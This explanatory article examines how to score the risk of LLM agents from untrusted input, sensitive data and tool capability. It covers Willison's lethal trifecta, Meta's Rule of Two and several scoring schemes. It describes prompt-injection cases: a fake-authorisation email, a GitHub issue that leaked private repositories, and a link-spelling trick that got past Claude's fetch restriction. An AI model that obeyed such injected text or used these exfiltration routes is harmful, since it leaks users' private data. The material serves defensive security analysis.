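# Scoring the risk of LLM agents from untrusted input, sensitive data and available actions

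## The three factors and why they are considered together

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that continues text) that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, search the web and manage mail. If an agent reads text that an attacker wrote, can reach valuable data and can act on the world, the attacker may be able to direct it against the person it works for without breaking into any system. Security researchers and government agencies have proposed several methods for judging this risk in a given agent. Many of these methods use the same three factors: how far outsiders can influence what the agent reads (taint), how much harm could result if its data were leaked or changed (sensitivity), and what its tools allow it to do (capability).

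### Agents and tool calls

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, emphasizes planning and acting over several steps more. Tools matter most for security. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into retrieval tools, which collect information (searching, reading a file), and execution tools, which change something (writing a file, sending an email, running a command).

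The model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, it "never runs anything on its own". The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, and ordinary code runs the operation. The application then sends the model everything so far, which OpenAI's *Function calling* lists as the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output. The model either writes its answer or requests another tool, in which case the process repeats.

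An inbox assistant at a small firm will serve as a running example. It reads mail from strangers, opens customer records and sends mail to any address. Its user types "deal with this morning's mail". The model requests the new messages, and code fetches them. One is from a customer asking where her order is, so the model requests her record, reads it, and then requests that a reply be sent. Each request passes through code that the firm controls, so the firm can refuse it. But every email and record fetched is added to the text the model uses to produce its next request, and strangers wrote some of that text.

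### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in a web page, document or email for the agent to read. The indirect form is the main worry for an inbox assistant. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies, though one attack can do both.

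The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site passes them to its database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the resemblance misleads people. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark which parts are data and train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one. David C regards these measures as attempts to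 add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. They make a successful attack less likely, but he thinks they may never eliminate the risk.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. For example, a stranger could email the inbox assistant, asking it to look up the firm's ten largest customers and forward their details to an "audit" address. When the assistant fetches the email during its normal work, the model requests the customer records, then requests to send them to that address. Both calls are well formed and use permissions that the firm deliberately granted.

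OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a similar email attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025. The email read like office correspondence and contained no command to ignore earlier instructions. It posed as a follow-up about restructuring materials, claimed that the recipient's assistant had "full authorization" to process employee profiles, and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails. That figure covers only one attack and one user prompt, and OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail.

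Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, go further and dispute the whole idea of "instructions hidden in data". They argue that an agent's legitimate work depends on what outsiders tell it. If an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it, the agent needs to establish whether the approval is real; the presence of an instruction is not the problem. A defence that cuts the agent off from all outside content will also block the refunds that the department head did approve. To test detection, they built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act, while the other made a neutral request. Two injection classifiers from Meta distinguished the versions at roughly the level of chance (scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is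 chance). The test is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, which saw only the email and not what the user had authorised. A second result is more troubling for the inbox assistant, because an automated search for attacks that manipulated context reached a 96.7% success rate against an email assistant, where fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time.

For the first factor, untrusted input, an assessor has to ask who could have written the text an agent reads. Grading the text by how suspicious it looks does not work if hostile text can look exactly like honest text.

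### Taint, sensitivity and capability

Data, or an agent's whole context, is tainted if an untrusted party may have influenced it. Taint depends on where text came from, so even an honest email from a stranger is tainted. An agent that reads only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff has low taint, while one that browses the open web has high taint. Who counts as untrusted depends on the deployment. An employee's typed request may be safe to trust, but a public customer-service bot should treat its users as possible attackers.

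Sensitivity is how much harm would follow if someone disclosed or corrupted the data the agent can reach. An agent that works only from published information scores low, and one that can open customers' personal records scores much higher. Corruption is easy to overlook when the data is public. A price list on a public website holds no secrets, but a firm could lose a lot of money if an attacker altered it.

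Capability means the actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. An agent that can only query one database, without changing anything, is at the low end. The computer-use agent, as IMDA describes it, is at the high end because it operates a computer and browser and can do almost anything a person could do at the same keyboard. Permissions matter as much as the list of tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies abroad, gives the example of an email assistant that has write access to any inbox, though it presumably needed access to only one.

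The word "capability" causes confusion because people in AI also use it for how clever a model is. IMDA lists "capabilities" as another name for the range of actions open to an agent, while the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of AI systems developing "capabilities" that nobody programmed. "Model ability" is a better name for how well the underlying model reasons and performs tasks, whatever tools it has. Capability and model ability can vary independently. A mediocre model has high capability if it can approve payments, and a brilliant model has low capability if it can only write replies to its user. Revoking a permission reduces an agent's capability without changing the model's ability.

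Model ability still affects risk, and can raise or lower it. OpenAI reports that as models became smarter, they fell less often for blunt injected commands, and attackers responded with social engineering. A more capable model can presumably also carry out a longer and more damaging plan once an attacker has misled it. IMDA also treats autonomy separately, which covers how far the agent chooses its own steps and how often a person must approve them.

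### Likelihood and loss

An attack needs an entry point, which security engineers call a source, and a point where it does damage, which they call a sink. For agents, OpenAI describes a source as something that gives the attacker influence over the system, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. A broader usage also counts the point where sensitive data enters as a source. In this broader sense, the inbox assistant has an untrusted source (the tool that fetches mail), a sensitive source (the tool that opens customer records) and a sink (the tool that sends mail).

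IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The simplest such function is a product:

risk = likelihood of a harmful event × loss if it happens

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hostile email in 200 succeeds against the assistant and that each success costs the firm $40,000. The expected loss is then $200 per hostile email. Halving either the success rate or the damage would reduce it to $100. If an attack could have several outcomes, the risk is the sum of each outcome's probability times its damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds exposure as a separate term. Exposure can also be treated as part of likelihood, by splitting likelihood into how often hostile text reaches the agent and how often that text works once it arrives.

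Taint mainly affects likelihood. The more outsiders can write into an agent's context, the more chances they have to steer it, so IMDA lists access to web pages and other untrusted data among the things that make injection more likely. Sensitivity mainly affects loss. It may also raise likelihood slightly, since valuable records attract more determined attackers, but IMDA counts access to sensitive data only under impact.

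An agent's capability affects the risk from both untrusted input and sensitive data. The Frontier Model Forum observes that every added tool "expands both its capability and its exposure". A retrieval tool can open a new way in for hostile text. An execution tool can give an attacker a way to send stolen data out, and without any such route, the attacker cannot get the records out even with a very persuasive email. Capability also determines how much harm a successful attack can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the inbox assistant, that means assuming an outsider can read the firm's customer records and write to anyone in the firm's name.

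The factors are not fully independent. Kim and colleagues grade agents on seven design dimensions, three of which closely match taint, sensitivity and capability. They call the dimensions conceptually orthogonal but concede that real implementations create dependencies between them. Giving an agent a web browser, for instance, raises both its taint and its capability. Such dependencies make it hard to isolate the effect of one factor, and an assessor who grades each factor separately may count the same browser twice.

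The factors are considered together because the risk from each depends on the others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in a chatbot isolated from other systems but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Similarly, knowing that an agent reads strangers' mail is of little use in judging its risk without also knowing what data it can open and what it can send.

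### Grading the inbox assistant

The scale below runs from 0 to 3 for each factor. It is an illustration and comes from no standard.

| Grade | Taint: who can influence what the agent reads | Sensitivity: the data it can reach | Capability: what it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only its own user | Published information | Reply to its user |
| 1 | Trusted colleagues | Routine internal notes | Look things up in internal systems |
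| 2 | A fixed list of outside parties | Ordinary personal data | Make internal changes that staff can undo |
| 3 | Anyone | Passwords, medical or bank records | Act on outsiders, or in ways that are hard to undo |

The inbox assistant gets 3 for taint because anyone with the firm's address can write to it. It gets 2 for sensitivity, assuming the customer records hold names, addresses and orders but no passwords or bank details. It gets 3 for capability because it can send email to any address, and sent email can't be reliably recalled. IMDA uses external email as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. A stricter scorer might reserve the top grade for agents that run arbitrary code and give the assistant a 2 for capability. The table in Kim and colleagues supports the order of the grades, if not the exact numbers, because an agent like this one would be at the highest of their three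 levels for input trust and for action, and at the middle level for access to sensitive data.

Even people who would accept all three grades disagree about how to use them. Some hold that danger requires all three factors at once. This idea underlies Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, and Meta's Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent session at most two of three risky properties. Others treat risk as a matter of degree and combine the grades in a formula, so that a firm can rank its agents by score. A third group looks for paths by which taint from untrusted input, such as a stranger's email, can spread through the agent's steps to an action such as sending mail.

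## The view that danger requires all three factors

The simplest way to combine taint, sensitivity and capability is to mark each as present or absent and call an agent dangerous only if all three are present. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed such a test for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage.

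### The lethal trifecta

Willison warns users against combining tools that together give an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data.

The combination permits theft because each factor supplies one step. The attacker's text reaches the model through the untrusted content. If the model follows that text, it fetches the private data and sends it wherever the attacker chose. If any one factor is missing, this particular theft fails, because there is no hostile text to follow, nothing private to take, or no way to send it out.

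Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, his running notes on such attacks, describes one from May 2025 in which a single product supplied all three factors. The product was GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents. Two researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, posted an issue (a public bug report) on a software project hosted on GitHub, asking for the project's description to list everything else its author was working on. When the author told an agent to look at the issues, the agent read his private projects and proposed a public change that named them.

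External communication includes any tool that can make a web request and any application that displays images or links, because the model can write stolen data into the web address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outbound route. He considers external communication the easiest of the three factors to remove without making an agent much less useful. But vendors cannot block it for users who assemble their own mix of tools, and he advises those users to avoid combining the three factors at all.

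Companies also sell filters, or "guardrails", that are supposed to recognise and block injected text. Willison calls a claimed catch rate of 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security, and has since used the same words about 99%. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through. If a filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each hostile email, an attacker who sends 14 has about an even chance of getting at least one past it, and one who sends 60 has about a 95% chance. Against a 99% filter, the attacker would need 69 emails for an even chance and about 300 for a 95% chance, which still takes little effort.

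Real attackers also learn from their failures. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports on a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. The original papers on most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. By repeatedly revising their attacks, the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

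### The Rule of Two

Meta took the name and form of its rule partly from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *Security* guidance tells programmers that code should do no more than two of three things: use a memory-unsafe language such as C++, process untrustworthy inputs, and run without a sandbox (a confined environment that limits the damage from a bug). Meta applies the same form to agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

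- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window that no longer contains the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says that the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". When a job is split into two sessions, the second still processes untrustworthy input if it opens a file in which the first saved a stranger's text.

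An agent may also move between permitted pairs within a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C, browsing the internet, and then switches to internal systems after losing the ability to communicate externally. The switch is one-way because hostile text from the web may still be in the context. If the agent could communicate externally again after reading internal data, the attack would again be possible. Meta omits the details of how to do this safely and tells developers to focus on breaking the chain from A through B to C.

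The main departure from the trifecta is "change state" in C, which means altering something that persists, for instance by overwriting a file, cancelling an order or changing a setting. B is also broader, since it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. Suppose an agent reads web pages and can delete files on a company's live servers, but cannot send anything out. It passes Willison's test because no data can leave, but it fails Meta's. Willison welcomed the change for this reason, though he objected that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without B. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can act only in places such as a tight sandbox. Meta also relabelled the two-property combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

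### Removing each property from the inbox assistant

The inbox assistant has all three properties when it processes the morning's mail on its own. Meta discusses a similar assistant, Email-Bot, and explains how removing any one property would stop an attack that uses an email containing instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them.

**Without A**, the assistant reads mail only from senders the firm trusts. The stranger's request for the ten largest customers never reaches the model, but neither does a first-time customer's question, so someone at the firm has to answer it. If the firm hears mostly from strangers, its staff must handle most of the mail themselves. The firm also has to assume that no attacker has taken over a trusted sender's account.

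**Without B**, the assistant has no access to customer records. A hostile email might still make it send something, but it would have no customer details to send. It could still explain the firm's returns policy, but it could no longer tell customers where their orders are. The firm would also have to give the assistant each message in a separate session, without the rest of the inbox, because the mailbox is full of private correspondence. On Ayzenberg's reading of B, an account that can write to anyone in the firm's name may also count as a sensitive system.

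**Without C**, the assistant reads everything and drafts replies, but sends them only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. The user can't leave it fully unattended, because she has to approve each reply to a stranger and any change to a customer's record, since that changes state. For this firm, this looks like the least disruptive choice.

The firm would still need to choose trusted recipients carefully. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these emails could contain images hosted on outside websites, and that opening such an email could leak data to an attacker.

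### Meta's three other examples

Meta works through three more hypothetical agents, each of which keeps a different pair of properties.

| Agent | Keeps | Restricts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B: searches the web and holds the user's private details | C | A person confirms every booking or payment; the agent opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed |
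| Web research assistant | A and C: reads arbitrary sites, fills in forms and sends requests | B | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins; the agent gets little private information beyond the user's prompt, and the user learns how it might be shared |
| Internal coding agent | B and C: reaches some production systems and changes them | A | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before it enters the context; people review items that the filter wrongly blocks |

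A company might choose to restrict A for the coding agent. Its developers want it to work at scale with few interruptions, so they would rather not require approval for every action, and most of what it reads comes from inside the company anyway. The travel assistant, by contrast, has to read the open web and know who is travelling, but a user will probably tolerate one confirmation before it pays for a hotel.

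In each case the restricted property is still partly present. The travel assistant makes bookings once the user agrees, and the research assistant has access to whatever the user typed. Before applying the rule, the developer has to judge whether a restriction is tight enough to count the property as absent.

### The test as a logical AND

Written as logic, Meta's test is:

danger = A AND B AND C

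where B means "private data OR sensitive systems" and C means "changes state OR communicates externally". Willison's trifecta is the narrower case with only private data in B and only external communication in C. If 1 stands for present and 0 for absent, AND is the same as multiplication: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and a single 0 makes the result 0. Of the eight possible combinations, seven pass and one fails.

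An assessor who grades each property has to choose the lowest grade that counts as having it. The inbox assistant scores 3 for untrusted input, 2 for sensitive data and 3 for available actions. If a 2 is enough, the assistant has all three properties and fails. If only a 3 counts, its ordinary customer records don't qualify as sensitive and it passes. Neither Willison nor Meta gives a numerical cut-off, so two careful assessors can reach opposite answers about the same agent.

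### Computing the test from tool tags

Software can apply the test if someone has tagged each tool with the properties it adds. It checks whether every property appears among the tags of the tools in a session. The check has to cover the whole session because users often combine tools from several sources.

Tool makers already publish some tags. A post on tool annotations from the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with outside parties. The defaults are cautious, so a program should assume that a tool without hints can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. But no hint marks a tool that reads private data, so these four alone cannot show that the trifecta is present. Several open proposals would add tags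 for trust and secrecy. Any such tag is only a claim by whoever runs the server, and a dishonest operator can label a tool read-only and delete files with it.

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, uses its own tags. As Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* explains, a file lists which of Willison's three properties each tool has. Before starting an agent, the program takes the union of the tags and refuses to go ahead if all three are present. The documentation works through an agent with these tools:

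| Tool | Private data | Untrusted input | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Yes | No | No |
| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on a GitHub issue | Yes | No | Yes |
| **All three tools together** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Bernstein refuses this agent. It would also refuse one without the commenting tool, because reading files and fetching web pages already cover all three columns. Such a check catches many ordinary agents. Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* lists default tags for 19 adapters, which connect it to coding agents such as Claude and Codex, and 16 of them have all three tags. Operators are supposed to narrow what these agents can do where the work allows. They can also set the check to warn instead of refuse, which the documentation recommends while they try unfamiliar tools.

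The documentation admits three blind spots:

- **Arguments.** The check knows which tool an agent may call but not what the agent will pass to it. A comment on a public issue and a comment on a private one look the same.
- **Undeclared network access.** If a coding agent reaches the internet by some route outside its listed tools, the tags do not show it. Bernstein tells operators to add network isolation and a sandbox.
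- **Untagged plugins.** Bernstein assumes that a tool with no tags has all three properties. This is the safe mistake to make, but it blocks harmless plugins until someone describes them.

The first of these can hide a real attack. Bernstein counts the README file (the introductory notes) of a downloaded software package as untrusted input, but tags its file-reading tool with private data only, since most files belong to the operator. An agent that can read files and push code to an outside repository therefore passes, even though a hostile README could contain instructions to publish a secret. Tagging every file as untrusted would catch this case but also refuse many agents that read only their owner's files. Toxic flow analysis, which traces how data could move between tools, is one attempt to improve on simply combining the tools' tags.

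### The case for a yes-or-no test

A yes-or-no test needs no weights. To add or multiply grades, someone has to decide how much an extra point of taint matters compared with an extra point of sensitivity, and there may be no data to settle it. When danger requires all three factors, the developer can rule it out by establishing that one is absent. If an agent has no way to send data out, it cannot send customer records to an attacker, whatever the other two grades are.

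Ordinary code can enforce the result. Bernstein makes its decision before the agent starts, so no text the agent later reads can change that decision. David C likewise recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model and constrain what the system can do. He cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let the stranger do.

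ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode is built on this idea. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort an answer, but an attacker has far fewer ways to get data out. In a statement reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI warns that connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques may leave some risk of data theft.

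Code can also enforce the wrong boundary. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in search results or earlier pages, so that an injected instruction could not make it build an address containing private data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this. Paul made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. The check allowed each link because it had appeared on a page Claude had already fetched, but the order in which Claude followed the links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

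The advantage that Willison stresses most is that the test does not depend on detecting attacks. An evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2026 somewhat weakens that argument. It covered "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most human approvals in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The filters that Willison wrote about in 2025 performed much worse. Still, even if all 720 attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the uncertainty is larger because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such check would stop a project whose instructions tell the agent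 to run a malicious package as a normal step in testing. For now, it seems reasonable to use detection as a second layer and to keep the structural test wherever the data is valuable.

### Limits that Meta states

Meta presents the Rule of Two as protection against the most severe results of prompt injection, and says an agent that satisfies it can still cause trouble. For example, a hostile web page may lead the agent to give its user false information, which Meta counts as a lower-consequence outcome. The rule also does not address an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, or its use to produce spam. Meta tells developers to keep following older principles, especially least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant with access to every mailbox in a firm may satisfy the Rule of Two but violate least privilege.

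Human approval is another weak point, since a user may click through a warning without reading it. Willison reports a test of this from Anthropic's auto-mode announcement. In a controlled study of 1,053 paid developers, the experimenters replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic has a product to promote, and approving a command in a paid study differs somewhat from approving an email to one's own customers. Even so, a firm that relies on approval to remove property C should not assume that its staff will catch a bad message among many good ones.

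Some jobs do not fit the rule. Meta's example is a background process that needs all three properties and runs when asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually be able to supervise such agents, which it describes as a subject for further research. For now, it still prefers conventional software restrictions and human approval.

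## The view that risk is a graded score

A yes-or-no test cannot rank agents that get the same result. The inbox assistant fails the Rule of Two when it works alone. So would a version that could also open customers' bank details and pay invoices, though an attacker could do far more damage with it. If a firm runs forty agents and fifteen fail, the test doesn't show its security engineer which one to start with. Agents that pass also get the same result, whether they have two of the three properties or none.

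Graded scores let an organisation match its scrutiny to the risk. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), short for "Know Your Agents", describes open-source governance software that scores agents from 0 to 100. An agent below 30 may run unattended in a sandbox, one from 30 to 59 can go into ordinary use with standard monitoring, one from 60 to 84 gets extra review, and anything higher needs explicit approval. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes three tiers for agents in banks, where a high tier brings closer testing but does not by itself take the agent out of service. A Tier 1 agent must pass simulated prompt-injection attacks and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning before it goes into use, while a Tier 3 agent needs only a check of its outputs.

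Combining the factors into a single score requires deciding how far a low grade on one offsets a high grade on another. The main schemes differ on this, so which of two agents scores as riskier can depend on the formula.

### Sum, product and maximum

The inbox assistant has grades of 3 for taint, 2 for sensitivity and 3 for capability. The simplest ways to combine them give:

- sum: 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, out of a possible 9;
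- product: 3 × 2 × 3 = 18, out of a possible 27;
- maximum: 3, out of a possible 3.

These totals are on different scales, so 18 and 8 can't be compared directly. The formulas differ in how they rank agents. Suppose the firm also has a payroll agent and an ordering agent. The payroll agent reads only what its user types, holds bank records and makes payments. The ordering agent reads mail from a fixed list of suppliers and updates internal stock records.

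| Agent | Taint | Sensitivity | Capability | Sum | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Payroll agent | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordering agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The payroll agent ties with the ordering agent under the sum, comes last under the product, and ties for first under the maximum.

Adding the grades lets a point on one factor replace a point on any other. This suits harms that can arise separately. For example, the payroll agent might pay the wrong person through its own mistake, even if no outsider can influence it. Taking the maximum scores an agent by its highest grade alone. This is cautious, but grades of 3, 0 and 0 give the same result as 3, 3 and 3.

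Multiplying the three factors gives a graded version of Willison's claim that data theft requires all three. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so the payroll agent scores zero however valuable its bank records are. This makes sense as a measure of prompt injection risk, because an attacker who cannot get text to the agent cannot succeed. But the input factor is zero only if no outsider's text reaches the agent, which is no longer true if the payroll agent's user pastes in a supplier's email. The product also leaves out the risk from the agent's own mistakes.

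In a product, equal proportional cuts have equal effects. Halving taint halves T × S × C, and so does halving sensitivity or capability, whatever the other two values are. Someone who thinks that taint matters more cannot fix this by putting a weight in front of it, since 2T × S × C doubles every agent's score and leaves the ranking as it was. The weight has to be an exponent. With T² × S × C, halving taint divides the score by four, while halving sensitivity still divides it by two. The inbox assistant then scores 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 out of 81. Taking logarithms shows why exponents work:

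log(risk) = a log T + b log S + c log C

The exponents a, b and c work like the weights in a weighted sum. This approach treats the grades as true quantities, which is doubtful for labels like "ordinary personal data".

Most of the published schemes described below add their factors. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead multiply an agent's potential impact by its autonomy, and *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), multiplies several measures of trust. Neither formula multiplies taint, sensitivity and capability together.

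### A weighted sum for agent skills

Agents can install "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that anyone may publish. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, propose a Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) for them. A language model acting as a judge reads the skill's files without running anything and grades five dimensions from 0 to 3. Then:

SARS = (2 IFR + 1.5 DG + 1.5 AI + 2 BR + 2 CA) / 2.7

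| Dimension | Weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Fidelity Risk (IFR) | 2 | No free text affects behaviour | Text stays within one fixed operation | Text can affect settings or the choice of tool | Text goes straight into the instructions |
| Data Gravity (DG) | 1.5 | Public | Internal but not sensitive | Personal data, credentials, financial records | Health records, private keys, means of payment |
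| Action Irreversibility (AI) | 1.5 | Only reads | Has a clear way to undo changes | Allows only partial reversal | Deletes, pays, publishes or sends messages |
| Blast Radius (BR) | 2 | The requesting user | A team | All users of a platform | Outside systems or third parties |
| Chain Amplification (CA) | 2 | No added danger from other skills | Marginal added danger | Opens attack paths, such as reading data and then sending it out | Lets an attacker spread, persist or steal data |

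The weights add up to 9 and the top grade is 3, so the largest possible total is 27. Dividing the total by 2.7 gives a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 or more are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and anything lower is Low. Hossain and colleagues advise reviewers to rank skills by score but to use these bands when deciding whether to approve a skill.

Data Gravity measures sensitivity, and Action Irreversibility and Blast Radius both measure capability. Instruction Fidelity Risk is closest to taint, but it grades how far text can steer the skill, regardless of who wrote the text.

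Hossain and colleagues give double weight to the dimensions that scanners of ordinary code are least able to detect and that, in their view, most directly govern harm from instructions. Data Gravity and Action Irreversibility get less weight because they overlap with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. Hossain and colleagues report a CVSS score beside each SARS score and did not want to count the same severity twice. They describe the weights as a design choice not fitted to data.

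The worked example is a hypothetical skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages. It gets 3 for Instruction Fidelity Risk, 2 for Data Gravity, 3 for Action Irreversibility, 1 for Blast Radius because only one mailbox is at stake, and 2 for Chain Amplification. Its score is 19.5 / 2.7, or about 7.2, which is High. The inbox assistant would plausibly get the same grades except for a 3 on Blast Radius, since it can write to anyone, which would raise its score to 8.7.

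To see whether the weights matter, Hossain and colleagues rescored two cases with equal weights. The average skill for memory poisoning (planting text in an agent's long-term memory to redirect it later) went from 6.65 to 6.59, and a skill for controlling Windows computers stayed at 8.0. Neither case tests the weights well, because the heavily weighted dimensions have about the same average grade as the others. The weights matter more when a skill's grades are uneven. Suppose a skill has fixed instructions, uses private keys to make irreversible payments, affects only its own user and gains nothing from other skills. It would get 3 each for Data Gravity and Action Irreversibility and 0 for the rest. Its score would be 3.3 (Low) with the published weights and 4.0 (Medium) with equal weights.

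SARS does separate some threats that CVSS rates as minor from harmless skills. Malicious skills that expose data had an average CVSS score of only 1.84, but their average grades give 5.1 in the SARS formula, compared with 1.7 for skills with no known problem. In the paper's most striking result, the judge caught all 78 malicious skills in a labelled set of 100, but it used an overall verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious rather than a SARS cut-off. Hossain and colleagues also report no false alarms among the 22 benign skills and a precision of 0.96, which cannot both be right because precision is exactly 1 when there are no false alarms.

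The score is useful for sorting large numbers of skills. By May 24, 2026, the project had run 1,299 evaluations of published skills, and SARS placed 48 of them in the High or Critical band. A marketplace with a few human reviewers could start with those.

### Scoring one action at a time

An agent's overall score stays the same whether it is looking up a postcode or wiring money abroad. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, scores each request that the agent makes, just before the software carries it out:

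risk score = min(100, capability + resource + context + history + anomaly)

| Term | Example values |
|---|---|
| Capability | Reading: 0; making a payment: 35 |
| Resource | Public: 0; sensitive: 15; restricted: 45 |
| Context | Request from outside the corporate network: 20; outside working hours: 15 |
| History over 24 hours | Recent denial: 20; unusual frequency: 15 |
| Anomaly | Repeated patterns of requests or denials: up to 30 |

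At the standard level of autonomy, the protocol approves requests that score 39 or less, sends those scoring 40 to 69 to a person for review, and denies those that score higher. A payment from a sensitive account scores 35 + 15 = 50, so a person must review it. The same payment outside working hours scores 65. If the request also comes from outside the corporate network, the total is 85 and the protocol denies it, although none of these terms would lead to a denial on its own.

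Fernandez wanted every decision to be reproducible from the request and the recorded history, so the scoring uses no language model. The score includes the last two terms because harm can build up from requests that look acceptable individually. In one experiment, an agent made 500 financial requests, each worth 35 points. A version of the protocol without memory approved all 500. The version with memory approved two, then started sending requests to a person, and after 11 it denied them.

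Another test shows how scoring risk differs from detecting an injection. Fernandez gave a small open model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, a weather tool whose results contained hidden instructions to transfer money. The model twice requested a transfer of 9,999 to the attacker's account. Each request scored 80, with 35 for a payment and 45 for a restricted account, and the protocol denied both. It then denied a legitimate $50 transfer to a savings account. That transfer also scored 80, because the experiment labelled every account as restricted.

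The formula has no term for taint. The weather lookup that brought in the hostile text scored 0, and a transfer gets 80 points whether the user or an attacker asked for it. This makes the protocol hard to manipulate, since no wording in an email can lower the score. But the firm has to set the points to stop dangerous payments whoever requests them, so honest users will sometimes be blocked. For the inbox assistant, reading a sensitive customer record would score 15 and go through every time, unless the history or context terms raised the score.

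### Maximum for data, sum for powers

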